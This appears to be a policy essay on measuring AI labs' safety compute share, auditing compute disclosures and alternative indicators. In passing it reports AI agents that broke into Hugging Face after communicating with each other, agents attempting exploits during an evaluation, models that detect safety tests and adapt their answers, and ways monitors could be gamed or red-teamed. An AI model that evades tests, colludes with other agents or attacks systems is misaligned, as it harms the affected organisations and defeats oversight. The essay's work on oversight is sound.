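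Even with the better denominator, the safety share can mislead if it is measured at only one time. At full speed, a lab is halfway through the capability scale after 15 months, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. A lab that starts with more than a third of its compute in safety, as in Gan's allocation paper, is back down to 5% by then. A regulator who looked only at the month 16 report couldn't distinguish this lab from one that had never gone above 5%, although the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 51% for the first lab and 75% for the second. A rule requiring a constant share would forbid the safer plan.

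Size matters too, but a bigger lab isn't necessarily safer. In the main version, learning depends only on the share, so a lab with four times as many chips learns no faster. In the version where the amount also counts, the larger lab would learn 1.5 times as fast under the same formula. But with four times the research compute, it would also advance twice as fast from any given level of capability, so it would learn only three quarters as much for each step forward with the same share.

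Competition can also undo some of the benefit of a larger share. When Gan raises every competing lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs raise their capability research share from 50% to 75%, because speeding up adds less risk when the race is safer. The probability falls from 75% to 54%. By the model's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if the capability research share had stayed at 50%. Competition would probably undo less of the benefit in reality, because the labs in this version gain nothing from serving customers and end up giving them no compute. But a minimum safety share wouldn't stop labs from speeding up unless it came with a limit on capability research.

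### When a low share is a warning

A share near zero may still be informative, even if 6% and 8% can't be ranked. Gan's formula supports this, since raising the share from 0% to 1% increases the speed of learning by 0.22, slightly more than raising it from 5% to 10%. But this result follows from the formula's square root, which is an assumption, and Gan never tests a policy with a safety share below 5%.

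For safety research alone, even a very low share leaves room for useful work. A tenth of a percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equaled about 1,700 H100 chips. The agents working on ten alignment failures used roughly 830 chip-hours of training, which that many chips could complete in about half an hour. A lab with a share of 0.1% might have a good small team or nobody who could use more compute.

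A low safety share is more informative if it includes monitoring, because monitoring has to grow with the work it covers. OpenAI's monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute of the work it monitors. At that rate, a lab that used 1% of its research compute for safety could monitor at most about a twentieth of its research, and doing so would leave no compute for other safety work. If AI agents did much of the lab's research, that would be a good reason to worry, unless the lab had found a way to monitor with much less compute.

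So the warning applies when a lab devotes up to about 1% of its research compute to safety, broadly defined, or perhaps up to 2% if the lab relies heavily on agents. Anthropic's 6% is well above that.

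## Whether outsiders could check a reported share

Even a warning at 1% requires a number that people outside the lab can trust, and so far each lab calculates its own. The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), regular reports of how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor. Lifland made the case for them on November 10, 2026, and a week later Dean and Larsen explained how to produce one. The company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs, adds them up and publishes the totals, which the auditor then verifies. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any single detail.

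### From a log of jobs to a published figure

The log has an entry for each job, with the chip-hours it used and the type of chip. For a research job, the entry also lists the owner, the location of the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For a job that runs a finished model, it lists the model, the amount of text and usually the transcript. Entries for monitoring point to the work being monitored, so an auditor could calculate how much of a lab's research the monitoring covers, which OpenAI's 20% overhead figure doesn't show.

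Logging can go wrong if some jobs never reach the database. Dean and Larsen's diagram shows seven possible attacks on the system, five of them at this stage. The company has also promised certain customers not to keep their transcripts, so their log entries will show how much text the model handled but not what it was doing.

People and AI systems then sort the jobs into categories, which is difficult even with a complete log. One invented entry in the diagram is a research job that runs a file called "evals.py" with a set of reinforcement learning tasks. It could be a test for dangerous capabilities or an experiment in making the next model better at coding. Somebody would have to read the code, and perhaps ask the job's owner, to know which.

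To add up the jobs, the company also has to convert hours on different chips into one unit. Suppose a lab uses 100,000 hours on old chips for safety research and 400,000 hours on new chips for capability research. Safety has 20% of the raw chip-hours. If a new chip counts as 2.5 old ones, the safety share is 9%, and if it counts as 4, the share is 6%. A new chip may be four times as fast at one kind of work and twice as fast at another, so a lab could honestly report either figure. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios.

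Financial accountants have detailed standards for choices like this, but compute accounting is new. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposed that developers count all the compute a project uses. It identified only one earlier source of public guidelines, the Frontier Model Forum, a group of major technology companies.

A large lab runs too many jobs for people to examine each one, so AI would do much of the sorting. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives an idea of the cost. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. The investigators were still unsure whether the AI was telling them the truth. They also had to ask OpenAI, the company under investigation, to raise their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens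 a minute. A compute auditor may have an easier task, since a few very large jobs can account for most of the chip-hours.

The published report would include the totals, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Executives could still lie in the report, or staff could deceive them. But Dean and Larsen expect the requirement to improve checks inside the company, because a chief executive and board facing penalties for false statements will want to be sure of their figures.

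### Mislabeled work and hidden work

Lifland divides the audit into confirming that the company uses its visible compute as it claims and confirming that it has no other compute. Financial auditors would call the first task classification and the second completeness. If a lab books capability research as safety research, the classification is wrong but the total is still correct. Research that a lab does on somebody else's chips is a completeness problem, much like a debt that a company keeps off its books by putting it in another firm.

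When a lab buys training data that a supplier generated, the payment appears in the lab's financial accounts, but the chip-hours used to generate the data don't appear in its log. Lifland adds that a lab could use a rival's publicly available model for its own research. To close part of this gap, the AI Futures Project proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

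According to Dean and Larsen, both problems can arise without explicit deception. A purchasing manager may buy data from a supplier because it is cheaper, and a team leader may sincerely believe that a reliability project is safety work. If the company has a target, managers will tend to make more of the choices that help meet it.

Hidden work distorts a safety share much less than mislabeled work does. Suppose the lab in Dean and Larsen's example, which spends 64 of its 100 units of compute on capability research and 4 on safety research, does another 20 units of unreported capability research on a supplier's chips. Capability research then takes 70% of the lab's compute, but the true safety share falls only from 4% to 3.3%. If the lab instead labels 4 of its original units of capability research as safety research, its reported safety share doubles to 8%.

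Audits of charities were better at catching missing costs than at correcting how charities divided the costs they reported. If the same is true of labs, auditors will be better at finding resources a lab left out than at correcting how it divided the reported ones between safety and other work, though the division matters more for the safety share.

Hardware checks have the same limitation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the electric current that an AI chip draws when it is idle, training a model or running one. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work (idling and running models), then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. The method can fail without any sign of failure if the operator secretly trains a model while the permitted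 work is being recorded. More importantly for the safety share, safety researchers also train models, and the experiment didn't test whether current can distinguish their training runs from anyone else's.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even a verified split between training and running models wouldn't be enough to expose covert AI development, and calls for evidence about each individual job. That argument assumes two hostile states with the world's best hackers, which is a harder case than an American company and its auditor. The technical tools aren't ready to use today, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert.

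For now, a stronger audit mostly means giving people more access. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to have as much access to a company as its most trusted employees, and it also wants interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance that an audit of an AI company can provide.

### What an error of 6% would mean

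Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a binding limit would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional audit measures could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure.

Their summary of this claim gives no unit. The most natural reading is 6% of all compute, since they express both their example disclosures and their proposed limit as shares of all compute. The table compares this with three other readings, on the assumption that the lab errs in its own favor and that any mislabeled capability research was initially counted as safety.

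| What the 6% is a percentage of | Possible error in units | True capability research, if reported as 64 | True safety research, if reported as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 6 | Up to 70 | As low as 0 |
| Research compute | 4.1 | Up to 68.1 | As low as 0 |
| Capability research | 3.8 | Up to 67.8 | As low as 0.2 |
| Each category separately | 3.8 for capability, 0.24 for safety | Up to 67.8 | As low as 3.8 |

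Only the last reading would make the audit precise enough to check a safety share of 4%. That reading is also the least plausible, because the auditor would have to measure safety research to within a quarter of a unit while missing nearly four units of capability research. On the other readings, the auditor could confirm that capability research takes roughly two-thirds of the lab's compute, but not that the lab does any meaningful amount of safety research.

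A higher minimum would be easier to verify. With an error of 6 percentage points, a lab could satisfy the AI Futures Project's starting minimum of 5% without doing any safety research, but a lab that reported 25% would be doing at least 19%. A low limit on capability research has a similar problem. Under the 15% cap that Dean and Larsen propose, a lab could report 15% but use 21%, 40% more than the rule allows, though still far below 64%.

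Changes in a lab's share may be easier to verify than its level. If a lab wrongly labels the same 3% of its compute as safety work in every report, a rise in its reported share from 7% to 9% is still a real increase of 2 percentage points. But a lab under pressure to show progress could produce the same rise by mislabeling another 2% of its compute.

### Checking only the safety work

However, an auditor can verify a minimum safety share mainly by checking the work that the lab presents as safety research, which is only 4 units in the example. The lab also has an incentive to help the auditor find that work. Verifying a limit on capability research is harder because the auditor has to search all the lab's compute, including any the lab is trying to hide.

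Dean and Larsen would have each company describe 30 randomly chosen projects, and this sample could serve this purpose. Because projects that use more compute are more likely to be chosen, the fraction of sampled projects that are mislabeled can be used to estimate the fraction of compute that is mislabeled. If a tenth of the compute in the safety column is mislabeled, the chance that all 30 projects are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If 6 of the 30 turn out to be mislabeled, the true fraction is probably between 8% and 39%, so about 2.4 to 3.7 of the 4 units that the lab reported would be real safety research. That range is wide, but it is much more informative than one that starts at zero.

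The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognize a mislabeled project. To do that, the auditor would need the project's code and results as well as the lab's description. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could do this reliably. Companies know much more about their research than a regulator does, and most projects probably mix safety work with capability work.

Its solution is to require a lab to publish the code and results of all the work it counted toward the minimum, with limited exceptions. If the lab used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. The auditor would then only have to check that the lab had published the work, without deciding what kind of research it was.

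If a lab has to publish its safety experiments, it may keep its best models and methods out of them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let labs withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. Even with publication, a lab could meet the minimum by running large, pointless experiments, although outsiders could at least see that they were pointless.

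The AI Futures Project considers another plan about as good as this one. A lab could keep its research private, and auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the lab stood to gain from any resulting capability insights. The minimum would change with those gains. This would protect trade secrets, but it would require the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

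### What a false number would cost a lab

The penalty for reporting a false safety share depends on where the lab publishes it. The table compares California's SB 53, which Dean and Larsen take as their starting point, with the main federal rules for companies that sell stock to the public.

| Where the number appears | What makes the company liable | Is an honest mistake enough? | Main consequence |
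|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | No, if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable | State penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Registration statement for a share sale | A false or misleading statement of a fact that matters to investors | Yes, for the company itself | Investors can recover losses |
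| Later annual and quarterly reports | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly | Generally no | Investors can recover losses, and regulators can seek penalties |

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a leading lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. The law's good-faith exception also excuses much of the distortion that worries Dean and Larsen, since a team leader who sincerely classifies a reliability project as safety work isn't lying.

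The law can also penalize a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise little in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker compliance framework that has no binding provisions on the company's internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

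A registration statement carries more serious liability. Anthropic filed one (Form S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026. Once a registration statement takes effect, people who buy the stock can sue over a false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the stock can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they would have reason to check a reported safety share before it went into the filing.

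But securities law protects investors, not people whom an unsafe AI system might harm. Suppose a lab reports a safety share of 6% and the true figure is 3%. Investors can recover money only if the error mattered to them and the share price fell because of it. Some might be pleased that more compute was going to products. The lab could also argue that calling a project safety research is an opinion, and courts are more reluctant to find a sincere opinion false than a statement of fact. Misstating total chip-hours would carry a greater legal risk.

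### What current rules require

Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a minimum safety share. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't specify how much compute, staff or money they must use. The EU code comes closer, because companies that sign it commit to giving the people responsible for managing the most serious risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. A lab could still comply with a safety share of 2% or 20% if the resources suited the risks.

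Amodei's latest principles for AI legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), don't center on a safety share either. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses them under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Evaluators with employee-like access could read a lab's job logs and question the people who ran the jobs, which is most of what an auditor would need to check a safety share.

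## Indicators that could replace or accompany the safety share

An evaluator with employee-like access to a lab could learn much more than its safety share, such as how much of its AI agents' activity the lab monitors, how long it tests a model before release, and how often managers refuse a safety team's request for compute. Outsiders also collect figures, such as incident counts and benchmark scores. The main questions about each indicator are whether it tracks the risk, whether outsiders can check it, how a lab could game it, and who publishes it now.

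Charity raters and oil companies have already had to look for better indicators, in both cases after relying on a poor one.

### What charity raters added to the overhead ratio

In June 2013, the heads of GuideStar, Charity Navigator and the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, three organizations that help American donors evaluate charities, published an open letter about the "overhead myth". They told donors that overhead is a poor measure of a charity's performance and asked them to also consider transparency, governance, leadership and results.

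GuideStar later let charities choose and post their own measures of progress, such as the number of people they had trained. Because the measures differed, donors couldn't easily compare charities, and a charity could leave out whatever had gone badly. In 2020 Charity Navigator began to score impact, leadership and culture alongside finances, and kept the program ratio as one part of the financial score.

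GiveWell goes furthest, because it estimates what a donation achieves. Suppose a charity spends $1 million on mosquito nets, which protect 72,000 young children. Without the nets, 6 in every 1,000 of these children would die of malaria, and the nets prevent 45% of those deaths:

lives saved = 72,000 × 0.006 × 0.45 ≈ 194

That comes to about $5,150 per life. These numbers are invented, but GiveWell's estimates for its top charities are also in the thousands of dollars.

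A cost-effectiveness estimate tracks what donors care about far better than a spending ratio does, but an error in any step of the calculation carries through to the result. In 2011, GiveWell discovered that a widely cited estimate of the cost-effectiveness of deworming was wrong by a factor of about 100. It found the mistakes only because it had obtained the spreadsheet behind the estimate.

For an AI lab, the equivalent of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates would be the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe per chip-hour of safety research. Gan's model produces such a figure, but Gan had to assume how productive safety research is, whereas GiveWell can draw on randomized trials of mosquito nets.

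### What the oil industry added to injury rates

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. BP had judged safety there largely by how often workers got hurt. The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, reported that 2004 had been the best year in the refinery's history by that measure, although accidents killed three workers that year.

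Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. A company can prevent many of these with handrails and gloves, but those don't stop a tower from overflowing. The unit's earlier incidents and start-ups had given better warnings. Investigators found that the unit had released flammable vapor in eight serious incidents over the previous decade, and that operators had overfilled the tower in most of its recent start-ups.

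In April 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The last column of the table gives a possible equivalent of each tier at an AI lab.

| Tier | What refineries count | Who sees it | Possible equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | The public | An agent breaks into another company's systems |
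| 2 | Smaller releases | The public | An agent leaves its test environment but does no damage |
| 3 | Occasions when a safety system had to act | The company | A monitor blocks a dangerous action |
| 4 | Lapses in routine, such as overdue inspections | The company | Nobody reviews a blocked action on time |

Events in the lower tiers happen much more often, so they can reveal a trend before a disaster happens. The managers of a refinery with one Tier 1 event every five years can't learn much from counting them, but if the refinery's Tier 3 events rise from 40 a year to 80, something is probably wrong. Companies keep these early warnings to themselves, which limits their use for accountability.

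Managers may not pay attention to better indicators. On 20 April 2010, BP and Transocean managers visited the Deepwater Horizon rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people.

### A cap on capability research

The most direct alternative to a minimum safety share is a cap on capability research. Dean and Larsen propose that from January 2027, a company should use no more than 15% of its compute for capability research. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress in which AI improves AI) by a year.

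A simple calculation gives a similar answer. In their invented disclosure, capability work takes 66% of compute, including the 2% whose output feeds back into training. Suppose the lab's total compute quadruples every year. Cutting 66% to 15% divides capability compute by 4.4, and the lab's growth makes up a factor of 4.4 in about 13 months:

delay = ln(66 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.07 years

From then on, the lab's capability compute stays 13 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Halving the cap to 7.5% would add only six months to the delay. The formula includes only compute, so the delay would be shorter if researchers learned to do more with fewer chips.

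The capability share is more closely tied to risk than the safety share because it affects how soon dangerous models arrive. An auditor could also measure it with a smaller relative error. But a lab could still relabel capability research or move it onto a supplier's chips. It could also do more capability research under the same limit by growing. With a 15% limit, it could use another 15 chips for capability research for every 85 it added for customers.

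Dean and Larsen themselves think a year's delay is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather restrict which models a lab may use for its own research. Lifland and Dean reply in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), published under their forum names, elifland and romeo. A lag of six months, for example, would let a lab do AI research only with models at least six months old, or no more capable than those. A freeze would instead bar a lab from using any model above a fixed level of capability for AI research.

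They find that caps work about as well as lags or slightly better, and think the best policy would combine them, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has more lasting benefits. This makes sense if AI keeps taking over more of the research, since losing access to the newest models sets a lab back only slightly while people still lead most of the work, but much more once AI leads it.

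The age of the model that a lab uses for research could be a useful indicator, because it would be easy to report and hard to relabel. Compute would still need auditing because, as Lifland points out, a lab could break a rule on model age by using chips that nobody monitors.

Another objection is that a cap would let China catch up. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable secrets to steal. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is about nine times as much AI compute, not a lead of a few months.

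Parrack also considers a serious difficulty for a cap, which is that China could perhaps pool its compute when the US can't. Suppose five American labs split nine units of compute equally and each puts 15% into capability research, while China pools its one unit and puts in 66%. The American labs together use 1.35 units for capability research, about twice China's 0.66. But each lab uses only 0.27, so unless the labs share their results, China has the largest single effort.

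### How much agent activity a lab monitors

A process indicator already exists for AI agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees the agents working on its own systems, and according to Wheatley it explained its methods so that other labs could produce the same figures. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (9bow, 2026), a Korean summary, reports that in August monitors checked 100% of agent actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the most popular internal platform alone.

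If the 0.002% block rate applies to all of the roughly one billion agent decisions that month, the monitors blocked about 20,000. People reviewed 50 cases a week, or roughly 220 that month, which equals about 1% of the number blocked. Automated monitors can therefore cover every decision while people check very few.

Coverage also doesn't show whether the monitors work. Suppose two labs each monitor all of a billion actions. At the first lab, 20,400 actions are harmful and the monitors catch 98% of them, so they block about 20,000 and miss about 400. At the second, 50,000 are harmful and the monitors catch 40%, so they block 20,000 and miss 30,000. Both labs would report coverage of 100% and a block rate of 0.002%.

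Anthropic's figures lack a detection rate, the share of harmful actions that the monitors catch. Nobody knows how many harmful actions occur, but testers can estimate the rate by planting some and counting how many the monitors catch. According to 9bow, outsiders could verify Anthropic's figures only if the detection rate for known kinds of misbehavior were published and independent testers tried to get past the monitors.

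Red-teaming a lab's monitoring systems can find weaknesses that coverage figures don't show. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in how OpenAI had been monitoring its own agents.

A lab could inflate its detection rate by tuning its monitors to the tests, so the testers would need to keep inventing new tests. It could also inflate coverage by leaving some systems out of the total. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators could check for both problems, provided they choose the tests themselves.

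### Refused requests and testing time

Another process indicator compares the share of requested compute that a lab refuses its safety teams with the share it refuses its capability teams. The Superalignment team, for example, had requests for compute rejected. Suppose a lab's safety teams ask for 100 units of compute in a quarter and get 40, while its capability teams ask for 1,000 and get 800. The lab has refused 60% of what the safety teams wanted and 20% of what the capability teams wanted. The comparison matters because a lab turns down many teams when chips are scarce.

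The rate at which a lab refuses safety researchers' requests for compute is evidence of whether they could use more, which the safety share doesn't measure. If they get everything they ask for, requiring a minimum share may only lead to pointless experiments. An auditor could compare the written requests with the compute each team received, but no lab publishes such figures.

The refusal rate for safety teams' requests would be easy to game. A manager could informally tell a safety team not to ask, which would bring the rate to zero. A team could also ask for twice what it needs. Confidential interviews with researchers would help with the first problem, and comparing requests with what teams later used would help with the second.

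Testing time is another possible indicator, because short tests can miss dangerous capabilities. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Companies promise less about when they will evaluate models than about most other safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' published safety policies. All twelve included some form of accountability, but only nine covered when or how often to evaluate models, and eight set out conditions for halting development. Even a firm schedule doesn't guarantee enough time for testing, because a company can test before every release but allow only three days each time.

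If labs had to report testing time, they could count time spent on an unfinished model and give testers the final version on the last day. The reported time should therefore cover only the version that customers will get. Labs should also report how many people tested the model and what access they had. Automated testing complicates comparisons, since a thousand AI agents might do in a day what used to take a team of people a month.

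### Incidents

A count of incidents is the most obvious outcome indicator. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed more about OpenAI's safeguards than any spending figure could have, but the facts came out in stages. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack, which earlier accounts had not revealed. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an investigation, according to 9bow, but most incidents will not get that much attention.

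A raw count can also make a careful lab look bad. Suppose one lab runs 10 million agent tasks and finds 10 incidents, while another runs 1 million and finds 2. The first lab has more incidents but half the rate. If the first lab catches every incident and the second catches only one in five, the second lab's true rate is ten times the first's, and it could keep its reported number low by not improving its detection.

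The best check on incident reporting comes from the organizations that an incident affects. Epoch AI published its own report in November after AI agents attempted exploits on its website during a safety evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs. The telemarketers' reports exposed missing costs at charities in the same way, because the telemarketers had their own records. This check doesn't work for incidents that stay inside a lab, because nobody outside has a record of them.

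Governments are starting to collect incident reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state will publish only anonymized summaries, so they won't help anyone compare labs. At the federal level, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting.

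Reporting events in tiers of severity, as refineries do, would improve on both systems. If labs also reported agents that left a test environment without doing harm, or dangerous actions that monitors blocked, there would be enough events to show a trend. Labs would need to agree on definitions first, and a regulator should not punish them for high numbers in the lower tiers, or labs will stop looking for these events.

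### Benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard tests that anyone with access to a model can run, so outsiders can check the scores without the lab's help. However, Ren and colleagues questioned in *Safetywashing* (2024) whether safety benchmarks measure safety or only how capable a model is.

One study collected dozens of models' scores on ordinary capability tests and used a statistical method to reduce each model's results to the single number that best summarized them. It then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark followed that number. Many followed it closely, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A lab could therefore train a bigger model, see its score on such a benchmark rise, and present ordinary progress as safety work. Scores on other benchmarks, including one that measures unethical behavior in text-based games,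 did not improve with capability.

A safety benchmark on which more capable models score higher can still be useful, since a model that gets medical facts right is safer to ask about medicine. But outsiders who want to hold a lab to account need to know what the lab did for safety beyond making its models more capable. They could compare models of similar capability or, as Ren and colleagues recommend, use benchmarks on which capability alone doesn't raise the score.

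OpenAI says that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, so a good score may show only that the model recognized the test. Labs can also train on situations like those in a test, as Anthropic did with its dilemmas about blackmail, and this can improve the score more than the behavior.

Newer tests focus more on what models do than on what they answer. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, doing worst. Large gaps are a good sign in an indicator, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between labs. But open-weight models also trail the best closed models in capability, so the comparison needs the check that Ren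 and colleagues applied, to see whether the safety scores mostly reflect capability.

### What outside reviewers found

Audits can combine all of these indicators, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence so far of what audits add. METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's regular reports on the risks from its models and found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the sample size, questions and framing made the results weak evidence about overall risk.

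In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This statement was true but left out the most useful information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

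METR therefore thought that the public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

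The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, so nobody could say with confidence whether the true figure was above or below two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main benchmark calculation gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A company with a threshold at two still has reason to choose wording that keeps it below the threshold, much as Chinese firms had reason to report R&D of exactly 3%. This incentive is not evidence that Anthropic did so deliberately.

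To learn this, METR needed a lot of access and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It took no payment from Anthropic, but the company gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and share its overall conclusions, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

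Some outside reviews are less thorough. Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and none of the review's conclusions changed. Still, a lab that wanted a gentler review could offer only this level of access and truthfully say that METR had reviewed its work. An audit finding is useful as an indicator only if readers also know what the auditor saw and who could block publication.

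### The AI Safety Index and the White House accord

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines many indicators into grades. In the summer 2026 edition, still the latest on the institute's website in early December, seven experts graded nine companies in six domains. The six domains in the 2025 editions were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They covered topics such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Safety staffing can't count for much in the comparison, since only one company gave the institute a number.

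Anthropic came first in five of the six domains, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026). The same experts criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. An average grade can hide such a concern. The ranking is also little evidence of whether the best company is safe enough. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (AFP, 2026) reports that the institute found the whole industry failing to address existential threats.

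The index is better at detecting changes in what companies promise. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Outsiders can check for such changes by comparing old and new documents. But a company can raise its grade by publishing better documents while changing little in its internal practices.

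Outside auditors may soon report more about what happens inside AI labs. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Under its timetable, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

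The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. Hiring an auditor will be a poor indicator, because all six labs should be able to say they have done it. The auditors' findings could be much more useful if the public can see them. The precedent isn't encouraging, since Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House decided in August not to release its framework for evaluating the most advanced models.

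Of these indicators, the detection rate in independent tests would probably complement the safety share best. It measures whether a safeguard works, and outsiders can repeat the test as models change. The refusal rate would be an easy second addition, and it helps show whether a low safety share reflects a shortage of chips or a lack of projects.

| Indicator | Does it track risk? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a lab game it? | Who publishes it now? |
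|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability share, for a cap | Yes, through the speed of progress | With an audit, and more precisely than the safety share | Relabel research or use a supplier's chips | No audited figures |
| Monitoring coverage | Only if the monitors work | With access to logs | Leave systems out of the total | Anthropic |
| Detection rate | Well, for the kinds of misbehavior tested | Yes, if outsiders run the tests | Tune monitors to the tests | No regular figures |
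| Refused compute requests | Partly, by revealing shortages | With access to requests and staff | Discourage teams from asking | Nobody |
| Testing time | Partly | Outside testers can confirm their own | Start the clock on an unfinished model | No regular figures |
| Disclosed incidents | Yes, but late and incompletely | When an affected party reports too | Look for fewer incidents | Some labs, affected organizations and METR |
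| Audit findings | Well, with deep access | As far as redactions allow | Limit access or redact evidence | METR, for some labs |
| Benchmark scores | Weakly, if they follow capability | Yes, for released models | Train on similar tests | Labs and independent testers |
| AI Safety Index | Partly | Mostly, from public documents | Improve documents, not practice | Future of Life Institute |
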